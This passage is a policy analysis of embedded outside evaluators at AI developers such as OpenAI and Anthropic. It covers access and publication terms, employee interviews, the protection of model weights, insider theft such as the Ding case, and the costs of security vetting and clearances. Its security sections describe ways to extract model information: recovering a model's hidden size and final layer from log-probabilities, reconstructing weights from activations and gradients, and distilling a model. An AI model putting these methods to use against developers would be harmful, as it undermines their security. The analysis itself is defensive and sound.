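| Planned public reports | Two | One |

If Apollo's six people work at OpenAI every weekday for four months, they will have about 520 person-days. On the same assumption, the two researchers in the summer pilot had at most 32, and the three who investigated the Hugging Face breach had 18. With the extra time, Apollo should be able to follow up a surprising result, whereas the Hugging Face investigators struggled to get through the records.

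OpenAI's promise about unfavourable information is useful, but Apollo may find it hard to enforce. If OpenAI withholds a file on security grounds, Apollo cannot read it to check whether the reason is genuine. The Air Force's nuclear software analysts are in a stronger position, because the program office must give them enough information to reach a definite conclusion.

Transluce has a different protection, which is that it will report publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers will not learn what the refused material contained, but a list of refusals would show whether they all concerned one awkward subject. Transluce can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. Transluce calls it an independent oversight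 committee and says it is independent of the managers who run the evaluations. The committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance, so neither side can appeal to a government official like the one who settled disagreements on Huawei's oversight board.

### Who may enter, and with what equipment

OpenAI must review and approve each Transluce evaluator before the pilot. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI has a right to approve individual evaluators in many cases besides Transluce's.

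Transluce's announcement mentions neither a security clearance nor a background check. The screening could well include a background check, but the announcement does not explain what OpenAI looks for, who conducts the screening or whether a rejected evaluator learns why. NASA, by contrast, gives contractors specific written reasons for refusing them an identity card and lets them appeal. The sample clauses OpenAI published in 2025 do not require a background check or a clearance either. Infobae's article on the Apollo agreement and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mention no vetting, though short news articles might easily leave it out.

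OpenAI could not simply ask the US government to clear these evaluators, because their work, as publicly described, involves company secrets rather than a classified contract. Any background check would probably have to be private.

Approving each evaluator by name lets OpenAI reasonably exclude someone with an undisclosed stake in a competitor, but it would also let the company exclude an especially persistent critic and cite security as the reason. NASA reduces this risk by keeping the developer out of decisions about vetting verifiers. A private developer could get closer to that arrangement by having an outside firm screen evaluators against written criteria and explain any refusal to the evaluator's employer.

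For the Transluce pilot, OpenAI will supply the devices, infrastructure and temporary workspace. Transluce can also use some of its own tools and tests on the models, so it does not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's software. Its staff will not accept payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing costs. This makes Transluce more financially independent than the cybersecurity assessors whom US defence contractors choose and pay.

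Company computers make it harder to carry files out, though how well they protect model weights depends on what they can access. They may also let OpenAI see which records an evaluator opens and which questions she asks the model. An engineer working in a developer's secure room faces much the same problem. This may not matter much for Transluce's task, since OpenAI already knows which tests are under review. It would matter more in an investigation of whether managers had concealed an incident, because the managers could see how close the investigators were to finding it.

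### Secrets and rivals

AI companies worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to an October Reuters report summarised by The Straits Times. The worry is reasonable because an evaluator who reads training code may learn a method that cost millions of dollars to develop. She can remember the idea without copying a file, so keeping her computer in the building does not prevent her from sharing it.

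Some evaluators also work with several developers. Goodfire is the clearest case, with commercial ties to two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI discussed buying it for more than $5 billion in the summer of 2026, according to The Information, as relayed by IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Goodfire's managers preferred to stay independent and sell their technology to several AI developers. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

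Goodfire's refusal of an offer worth more than four times its February valuation may be a sign of independence, but a company that hopes to sell to OpenAI for years has a reason not to embarrass it. OpenAI, meanwhile, is giving a company partly funded by Anthropic a close view of its training runs. Anthropic's investment is small relative to Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation, so it probably brings little influence, but OpenAI would want to know about it before opening its systems.

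OpenAI's protocols cover both disclosure, which helps with ties that already exist, and cooling-off periods, which help with later ones. A cooling-off period generally makes someone wait to take a job that would conflict with her earlier work, so that some of what she learned should be out of date by the time she starts. The Air Force makes former nuclear verifiers wait three years before joining the developer's work on the same program. An AI developer would mainly want to stop evaluators from moving to a competitor, but it should arguably accept a limit on hiring them itself, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at OpenAI may write a gentler report.

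METR and Transluce are nonprofits that study AI models and do not sell rival ones, so developers have less to fear from these organisations than from staff who leave them. A ban on competing, like the one that reassures rocket companies about the Aerospace Corporation, would therefore add little.

### Talking to employees

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that documents often do not explain why someone made a decision, and that employees can tell an evaluator which records to ask for. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR.

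OpenAI selects the employees who may talk to Apollo, although UA.News reports that Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the evaluators, they must involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive. Infobae reports that Apollo must send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI.

This restriction resembles need-to-know and has the same weakness. OpenAI does no harm by keeping an evaluator of its training methods away from staff who work on unrelated products. But an engineer outside the approved group who thinks her team ignored a warning can contact Apollo only if she accepts that her employer will find out before she has explained the problem. Many people in her position would probably say nothing.

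OpenAI told NPR that evaluators may ask to speak to employees who are not already on the approved list. This helps when Apollo knows whom to ask for, but not much when only the employee knows that something has gone wrong. OpenAI could let that employee speak to Apollo and still protect its secrets if, for example, the employee first approached a member of the Safety and Security Committee in confidence.

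Under a second rule, Apollo may not publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For instance, an engineer might say that her team changed a model's rewards halfway through training. Apollo could look for the change in the training records. If it found no usable evidence there, it could ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's statement in writing. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

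The rule is sensible because an engineer may misremember or repeat a rumour. Apollo's access to training records should let it confirm many technical statements. The rule is harder to satisfy for unrecorded conversations in meetings, which may be the best evidence of how managers weighed safety against speed.

### What the evaluators may publish

OpenAI's 2025 clauses gave it a right to approve publications. The summer pilot allowed METR and Redwood to publish only a broad summary, while OpenAI received the full 61-page report. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two groups could not independently disclose the redactions. Readers of the summary therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had removed a trade secret or an important finding.

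The November terms let evaluators disclose more than the 2025 sample clauses, under which an evaluator would have needed OpenAI's permission even to reveal the terms of the contract. Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a finding, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control over its report and can say publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions had a meaningful effect. It will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard on minimum operating conditions.

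However, Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. GovAI's main reason for embedding evaluators was that some risks arise inside the developer, before the public sees a model. If Transluce finds such a risk in an unreleased model, the public will not learn about it from the report, but the Safety and Security Committee, which sits above the company's managers, will receive the full findings unredacted.

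Giving a developer time to repair a fault before publication is less controversial. Publishing a working attack before the fault is fixed would help attackers, so security researchers commonly wait. The delay needs an end date, though, or a developer could postpone an embarrassing report by working slowly on the repair.

### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce says its access in its own pilot "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Von Arx told NPR that evaluators' access across the programme was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate and has given each organisation different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the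 evaluators' own announcements support several of its points.

OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October. By METR's standard, its access should be compared with that of an employee who studies alignment. Such an employee would not need permission to talk to most colleagues and would normally have the message history of the team she worked with.

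OpenAI has dismissed three employees who worked on safety, and all three said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach. He argued that embedded auditing can achieve its aims only if auditors get the same access as an employee, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

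Korbak has reason to be angry with his former employer, but he knows from experience what outside investigators needed. The NPR story does not include a reason for the dismissals or a comment from OpenAI about them, so it does not establish that the dismissals had anything to do with the evaluators.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time" and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. In its announcement, as ITPro quotes it, OpenAI promises "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data.

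This defence is partly right. No law made OpenAI sign these agreements, and a company that has never had six outsiders in its offices for four months has good reason to begin cautiously. Full access to Slack would also expose private conversations and business plans unrelated to safety. But these are reasons to limit evaluators to the relevant channels, such as those used by the teams under assessment, not to deny them access to Slack altogether.

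Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluations and considers the partners credible, but he thinks the evaluations clearly do not meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI justified the programme by citing its obligations under the White House accord of 29 September and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. This suggests a retreat to him, though he hopes the pilot will be a step towards the full promise.

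Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not finalised the details. That agreement should provide better evidence, because Transluce's report on the first six weeks will show which requests OpenAI refused, and the new terms will show whether it now grants any of them.

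## What vetting would do for the security of model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Developers therefore have good reason to worry about giving outsiders access to the weights. Evaluators could also cause other losses, and vetting would help with some of them much more than others.

An evaluator might steal the weights or other files. A foreign state might recruit or threaten her. Someone might break into her laptop or account without her knowledge. She might take what she has learned to a rival developer, or misuse the model, for instance by using a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack.

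| Loss | Background check or clearance | Secure room | Company device | Cooling-off period | Technical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate theft | May reveal a bad record, but not a later decision to steal | Keeps out phones and storage devices | Makes copying harder and records attempts | No effect | Keeps the weights where she cannot read them |
| Recruitment or coercion by a state | May reveal debts or foreign ties; a government can also consult its own intelligence | As for theft | As for theft | No effect | Reduces what she could hand over |
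| Compromised laptop or account | Almost no effect | Helps if nobody can log in from outside | Helps if the developer secures it well | No effect | Hardware keys and accounts that expire |
| Know-how carried to a rival | May reveal a tie to the rival | No effect on what she remembers | No effect on what she remembers | Delays the move until some of the knowledge is out of date | Restricts what she sees |
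| Misuse of the model | May reveal a bad record | Lets staff supervise her | Records her queries | No effect | Caps on queries, tools and time |

A background check offers almost no protection against a compromised account, because an attacker with an honest evaluator's password gets the same access she has. A data theft in August 2025 did not require anyone at the affected companies to be dishonest. Attackers stole login tokens from a chatbot made by the software company Salesloft and used them to take large amounts of customer data from Salesforce, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026).

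### When an evaluator could copy the weights

An evaluator with black-box access doesn't have the weights, but she could use the model's answers to train another model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this through OpenAI's ordinary customer interface. Any customer can attempt distillation, so vetting evaluators would leave the main route open. Evaluators sometimes get material that customers don't, such as the model's full reasoning or a version without safeguards. A cap on the number of queries would protect that material more directly than a background check.

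Some evaluators get an intermediate level of access, called grey-box access, which may include log-probabilities, the model's scores for how likely each possible next word is. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that these scores can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Suppose a model's last layer calculates scores for 100,000 possible words from 8,000 internal numbers. The scores can then vary in at most 8,000 independent ways, however many prompts the evaluator tries. If she collects the full scores for somewhat more than 8,000 prompts, she can work out how many internal numbers there are, which the developer may regard as secret, and recover the last layer in a scrambled form. That layer has 800 million weights (100,000 × 8,000), less than a thousandth of a model with a trillion weights.

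White-box tools give an evaluator deeper access to a model, but they need not give her the weights. She might run a prompt on the developer's server and get back only the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model calculates on the way to its answer. Charnock and colleagues caution that someone with access to activations and gradients (which measure how small changes would affect the result) might be able to reconstruct some of the weights. They think running the tools through a controlled interface, or on the developer's premises, reduces this risk.

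The developer can also limit how much data leaves the server. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends work on software and hardware limits that would make stealing a complete set of weights infeasible. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A thief could copy that in about 13 minutes over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second, but would need nearly three years under a limit of one gigabyte a day.

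Such a strict limit would also hinder honest research. If the same model has 100 layers, each with 8,000 activations of two bytes, each word-piece produces 1.6 megabytes of activations. The evaluator would use up her daily gigabyte on about 600 word-pieces, or roughly a page of text. To study longer conversations, she would have to run her analysis on the developer's server and take away only the results.

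An evaluator who has the weights on a machine she controls can copy them, so the developer depends entirely on her honesty and her organisation's security. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model, including the weights, to researchers it had approved, and the complete model ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors made worse by inadequate protection. Meta's approval was not a security investigation, so the leak does not test how well clearances work. But it shows the danger of sending weights to many people, because a single leak is enough to make them public.

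For most evaluations, then, the developer can prevent outright copying of the weights without knowing anything about the evaluator's character. Vetting matters most when the evaluator has the weights or works on systems from which she could reach them.

### Access levels and the EU code

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, so that developers, evaluators and governments can describe access in the same terms. They match the levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories agree to give outside evaluators appropriate access. The code does not define "appropriate" but allows for three standards.

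| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable | Matching standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses low systemic risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, a release that depends on the results, or a case where technical tools can protect the developer's secrets | "more innovative" processes |

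The code also sets a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations, whereas the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Hurel and colleagues, signatories must provide access, where appropriate, to a model's internal components and to versions without safeguards. A developer could read these terms generously or narrowly. If AL1 counts as best practice, a company could claim to follow the code while showing evaluators very little.

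The label AL3 does not show how exposed a model's weights are to theft. Charnock and colleagues include activations, gradients and the ability to retrain the model in particular ways, all of which a developer could provide through an interface that never releases the weights. Hurel and colleagues define AL3 as full access to the weights, architecture and training data. Two developers could therefore both promise AL3 and face very different risks of theft. An agreement should probably specify whether the evaluator can read the weights and whose computer stores them.

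### RUSI's access-risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for the think tank RUSI after three workshops in late 2025. The paper reflects discussions with 39 experts, including staff from AI developers. It lists the kinds of access an evaluator might have and rates how much each one contributes to different security risks. A high rating means that the access is a primary means of attack, without which the attack would be significantly harder. Medium means that it helps an attacker substantially, and low means that its contribution is limited or indirect. The ratings most relevant to losing a model are as follows:

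| Type of access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding the model from know-how | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Reading its internals | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Changing its internals | Medium | Not rated | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | High | Medium |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

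Reading a model's internals is the only type of access rated high for theft risk. Details of how a developer chose and prepared its training data, however, could help a competitor build a similar model without copying any weights. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest type of access overall, partly because an evaluator could sabotage the model, much as a dishonest verifier could tamper with nuclear weapon software.

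The ratings are expert judgements, which the paper calls indicative. They don't show how often evaluators have caused any of these losses, and some of the risks are hypothetical. Google supported the work, and as a developer it has an interest in how people see the risks of outside access. Even so, the paper argues against blanket restrictions and recommends matching the protections to the access granted.

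Vetting is a small part of the controls the paper recommends. The paper lists security screening of personnel as a protection against model theft, and vetting of outside organisations as a protection against weaponisation, meaning the use of a model to do real harm. For stolen credentials and accounts that stay open too long, it relies on hardware keys, monitoring, and automatic expiry. To protect against theft, it also recommends logging evaluators' sessions and using computers from which nobody can export the weights.

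### Clean rooms, clean teams and sealed computers

Companies considering a merger face a similar problem, because they have to examine each other's secrets and may remain competitors if the deal fails. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests borrowing two of these companies' methods. The first is a clean room, an isolated physical or digital space for analysing sensitive information. The second is a clean team, a group that may see the information but takes no part in decisions where knowing it could create a conflict of interest.

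At an AI developer, one or two evaluators might act as a clean team. They would read the training code in a clean room, tell their colleagues only what the assessment requires, and then stay off their organisation's work for rival developers. This addresses a risk that Charnock and colleagues also raise, that an evaluator with several clients could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A background check would do little to prevent this, because even an honest evaluator could do it.

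Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between developers and auditing organisations. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, they suggest letting a recent employee do a narrow technical task under someone else's direction. That seems a reasonable compromise for a specialist who knows one testing method, but it would work less well if the task required reading the most valuable parts of a rival's code.

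The evaluator also has secrets to protect, because a developer that can see her test questions could train the model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want testing environments that prevent leaks and also stop the developer from observing or influencing the tests. A company laptop prevents leaks but may still let the developer observe or influence the tests.

Secure enclaves could meet both. An enclave is a sealed part of a processor that keeps data hidden even from the person who runs the computer. A test could work like this:

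1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test and release only certain results.
2. The enclave produces a signed report that identifies the program it has loaded.
3. Both sides check the report. The developer then sends its weights in encrypted form, and the evaluator sends her questions in the same way.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases the agreed results.

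Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried a system that hides the evaluator's questions from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator. They used software from OpenMined and enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues point out that both sides currently have to be online at the same time.

In 2025, Mitch and colleagues said that nobody had yet used this kind of protection at the scale needed to train and run frontier models, which may soon mean millions of chips in a single data centre. Evaluation should be easier to start with, because testing a model takes far less hardware than training it or serving all its customers. A 1,000-gigabyte model would fit in the memory of about 13 H100s, plus some extra chips for working space.

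A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical alternative that lets a developer prove that a particular model produced a particular result without revealing the weights. This could help confirm, for example, that the developer's published test scores came from the model it released. But these proofs require a lot of computation for a large model. They also suit fixed claims better than open-ended investigation, because an evaluator who finds something odd will want to change her questions.

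These methods would make vetting less important for protecting weights, but they can't protect what an evaluator learns when she interviews staff or reads records of their decisions. The embedded evaluators who entered developers' offices in 2026 wanted that kind of access.

### RAND's advice on weights and people

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* graded defences in five levels, from those that stop amateurs to those that could withstand the most capable states. Level 3 was the first meant to stop malicious insiders. A later report by Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from Levels 2 to 4 with existing security standards and found that some had no detailed standard. These included monitoring every interaction with the weights, having testers try to steal them, and vetting investors for foreign influence. The report did not list the screening of ordinary staff among the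 most important gaps, and general security standards have long covered such screening.

Mitch and colleagues recommend that the US government help AI developers vet their employees through its existing screening programmes for people outside government, such as those for transport workers. This screening would be lighter than a clearance and not depend on a classified contract. The proposal covers employees, but evaluators with similar access could reasonably go through the same screening.

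The report discusses clearances mainly as a way for agencies to share threat intelligence with a few people at each developer. It warns that those people could tell colleagues little of what they learned, and that they would need a SCIF. An evaluator with a clearance would face the same limits.

### The theft of Google's AI secrets

The best-documented recent theft by an AI insider involved an employee rather than an outside evaluator, and data-centre secrets rather than model weights. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, moved more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over roughly a year. The files described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large AI models. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*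 reports that prosecutors told the jury he copied internal documents into Apple's Notes app and uploaded them as PDFs.

Several months after Ding started moving the files, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded a Chinese company. He didn't tell Google about the offer or the company. Prosecutors said he also had an intern use his Google identity card while Ding was in China, so that he would appear to be at work.

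In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out part of the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reported that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties.

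The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Ding was also fined $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports a fine of $25,000.

A security investigation in 2019 would probably have found nothing about the theft, because Ding began taking the files about three years later. Later record checks would not normally have revealed a private job offer. A clearance would have added a duty to report certain foreign contacts, but he was already hiding such contacts from his employer. Google could have acted much sooner if its systems had blocked the copying or raised an alarm when it began.

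A short visit reduces this problem. If an evaluator passes a check in November and works at a developer for six weeks, her circumstances have little time to change. The problem returns if a developer relies on a status she obtained four years earlier.

Government clearances have failed in similar ways. Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance when he copied files from the National Security Agency in 2013, and so did Jack Teixeira when he posted military secrets online about a decade later. Aldrich Ames of the CIA passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow. These cases prove that investigations miss people, but they do not give a failure rate. Millions of Americans hold clearances, and nobody knows how many spies have escaped notice or how many would-be spies the process has deterred. That makes it hard to say how much better a clearance is than an ordinary background check.

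### A worked example of screening

Even a fairly accurate check performs poorly when very few applicants are dishonest. In the table below, which uses invented figures, 10,000 people apply to become evaluators, and ten of them would steal a developer's secrets if accepted. A lenient check refuses 20 percent of these offenders and 1 percent of the honest applicants, a moderate check refuses 50 percent and 5 percent, and a strict check refuses 80 percent and 20 percent. The last column gives the chance that a developer who picks 50 of the successful applicants at random picks at least one offender.

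| Check | Offenders refused | Offenders missed | Honest people refused | Chance of an offender among 50 evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4.9% |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | About 100 | 4.0% |
| Moderate | 5 | 5 | About 500 | 2.6% |
| Strict | 8 | 2 | About 2,000 | 1.2% |

The moderate check nearly halves the developer's risk, but it still lets half the offenders through, and about 99 percent of the people it refuses are innocent. If offenders were ten times rarer, it would refuse about 1,000 innocent people for each offender it stopped.

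Suppose that only five of the 50 evaluators can read the weights. Without any vetting, the chance that one of those five is an offender is about 0.5 percent, less than half the risk of letting all 50 read the weights after the strict check. If the developer applies the strict check to those five, the risk falls to about 0.1 percent. The developer would turn away about one honest candidate to fill the five places, compared with about 12 to fill all 50.

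The example assumes that offenders are no more likely than anyone else to seek the five sensitive posts. A real spy would try to get one of them, so limiting access would help less. That makes careful screening for those posts more valuable.

### The case for government vetting

Governments have information that developers lack. A company can check a candidate's employment, debts and criminal record, but it usually can't find out whether one of her regular contacts is a foreign intelligence officer. British vetting, for example, draws on Security Service records. Access to this kind of information is the best argument for involving a government, because states are the most capable of stealing model weights.

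The value of vetting depends on what the government already knows. A state could recruit someone with no suspicious connections, or approach someone after the check. According to the US Department of Justice, Chinese talent programmes offer researchers salaries, research funds and laboratory space in exchange for passing on their knowledge. Ding applied to one of these programmes only in late 2023, months after he had taken the files, so learning of the application would not have prevented the theft.

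Vetting may also deter people. Lying on a US government security form is a crime, so someone with something to hide may not apply. At Huawei's centre in Banbury, some recruits resigned when they saw the questionnaire, although the published reports don't suggest that any of them were spies. The deterrent is weaker after the check, because the penalty for stealing unclassified weights still comes mainly from trade-secret law. That law allowed up to ten years in prison for each of Ding's seven counts, and he received less than one year in total. Logs that would catch a thief quickly may deter her more than a form she signed years before.

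A government status could also spare evaluators from repeating the same checks for every developer. One model is the Pentagon's cybersecurity assessors, whom the government investigates without giving them access to classified information. A similar investigation for AI evaluators could cover identity, criminal record, finances and foreign ties, and each developer could accept the result. The investigation could not settle conflicts of interest, because those depend on the developer. A researcher with a stake in Anthropic might be acceptable to Anthropic if the stake is disclosed, but a serious concern for OpenAI.

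Vetting would also give the government influence over who may evaluate AI models, and the government could misuse it to exclude its critics, as a developer could. Written criteria and a right of appeal would make this harder. The government could also keep vetting voluntary and advise developers to ask for it only when an evaluator can read weights or reach the systems that hold them. An evaluator who only queries a model through the developer's interface would then need no government check, unless the test involved classified information.

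## What vetting would do to the pool of evaluators

Vetting rules for AI evaluators would apply to very few people. Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work. If vetting excluded half of their staff, developers' secrets might be safer, but fewer people would be left to test whether models are safe.

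### How many evaluators there are

METR is probably the best known of these organisations. Its website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff. METR has grown steadily. Its undated job notice *Operations Lead* described a team of about 25, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* later called it a 30-person nonprofit. CNBC (2026) reported that it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff by October 2026.

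Donors have increased their support faster than the evaluators have been able to hire. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organization was short of talent rather than money. METR's job notices offered salaries of up to $503,000.

The table below also draws on Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) and Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026).

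| Organisation | Staff | Recent growth or funding |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Under 50 | Donors committed about $71 million in six months of 2026, against $13.6 million in all of 2024 |
| Vals AI, a company that tests models on the tasks of particular industries | About 30 | Grew from eight employees during 2026 and announced $40 million of funding in August |
| AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that designs standards for audits | 14 in its budget | Had raised $7.5 million of a $13 million goal by January 2026 |
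| Apollo Research | Total not given | Had three people in San Francisco in May 2026 and wanted at least ten by the end of the year |

If there are 36 organisations, each with five to 15 people who can evaluate an advanced model, the whole pool is roughly 180 to 540 people. The number per organisation is a guess. Far fewer people have investigated a developer's training records or internal systems, because developers have only recently begun to allow it.

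Nationality matters a great deal for clearances, but the staff pages of METR and Apollo Research do not list it. Both appear to recruit abroad. METR's old job notice mentions immigration lawyers among its outside contractors, and Apollo offers every open role in London and San Francisco, with visa sponsorship.

### How many evaluators the pledges and laws would need

In October Anthropic agreed to give six METR researchers the same access as employees. Those six are about a quarter of the technical staff METR lists, and METR also has an assessment to do at OpenAI. Anthropic is separately bringing in staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and paying for their work.

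Some security specialists thought Anthropic's arrangement with METR was far too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. He pointed out that large banks, Anthropic's own comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners.

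Six companies signed the White House accord in September and pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. If each took one full-time team of six, the size of Apollo's team at OpenAI, they would need 36 people. If each took separate teams of that size for hacking, biology and alignment, they would need 108 people. Some may choose an accounting or consulting firm instead, which would bring new people into the field, though they might not know how to test a model.

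State laws will add to the demand for auditors. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that Illinois passed a law in July on auditing AI companies against their own promises. In September California's governor signed two laws on outside AI auditors, which these bills usually call independent verification organisations. CNBC reports that one law sets up a framework for these organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors.

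A Massachusetts bill, which legislators were still negotiating in mid-November, would require much more. Auditors would check each company's compliance every year and evaluate its models for catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Apollo's assessment of OpenAI takes six people four months. At that pace, the risk evaluations alone would keep a team of six busy at each company all year. Irwin quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the skills involved, as saying that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions these audits raise.

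A state cannot give its auditors federal security clearances. An audit under state law would not entitle an auditor's employer to request a clearance either, because the audit isn't a classified contract.

### The wait for a clearance

An initial Secret clearance for a defence contractor's employee now takes 197 days on average, and a Top Secret clearance takes 243, according to the careers site ClearanceJobs. For a Secret clearance, the investigation takes 59 days and the decision that follows takes 117, so hiring more investigators would not shorten the longest stage.

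Officials also publish lower numbers, which measure different things. The table compares the newest contractor figures with those in ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), a job-board article by Jones, *DCSA Processing Times*, and the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the government's vetting reform.

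| What the figure covers | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process, contractors, all cases | 197 days | 243 days |
| Whole process, contractors, fastest 90 percent of cases, October to December 2025 | 156 days | 227 days |
| Whole process, entire government, second half of 2025 | 92 days | 205 days |
| Investigation only, fastest 90 percent of cases | 40 days | 60 days |

The government-wide average is a poor guide for an AI evaluator because it includes a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains. It has also been revised. Jones found that the council first gave 104 days for Secret clearances and later 92 for the same quarter, without mentioning the change. The first two rows of the table don't prove that contractors' waits have grown, since one covers all cases and the other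 leaves out the slowest tenth. The trend is clearer for Top Secret clearances over a longer period, as GAO found that average times for new ones rose consistently from fiscal year 2022 to 2025.

The queue of pending investigations also grew, from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. The Performance Accountability Council blames a surge in requests from the military and other agencies, and alerts from the automated checks on people who are already cleared. Even 300 evaluators would add only about 0.2 percent to the queue, so the government could move them to the front while delaying others very little.

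Without such priority, the process is far too slow for developers' testing schedules. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four working days with OpenAI's Astra. An evaluator would therefore need her clearance before anyone offered her the job. But the rules forbid contractors to keep a reserve of cleared staff, so she could be ready in time only if her employer already needed her for classified work.

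The government normally pays for the investigation, and the employer bears the cost of the delay. At the top of METR's salary range, 197 days of pay comes to about $271,000. METR would lose that much only if the researcher had no other work to do, which is unlikely because METR is so short of people. The loss could be serious for a small firm that hired someone specifically for a classified test.

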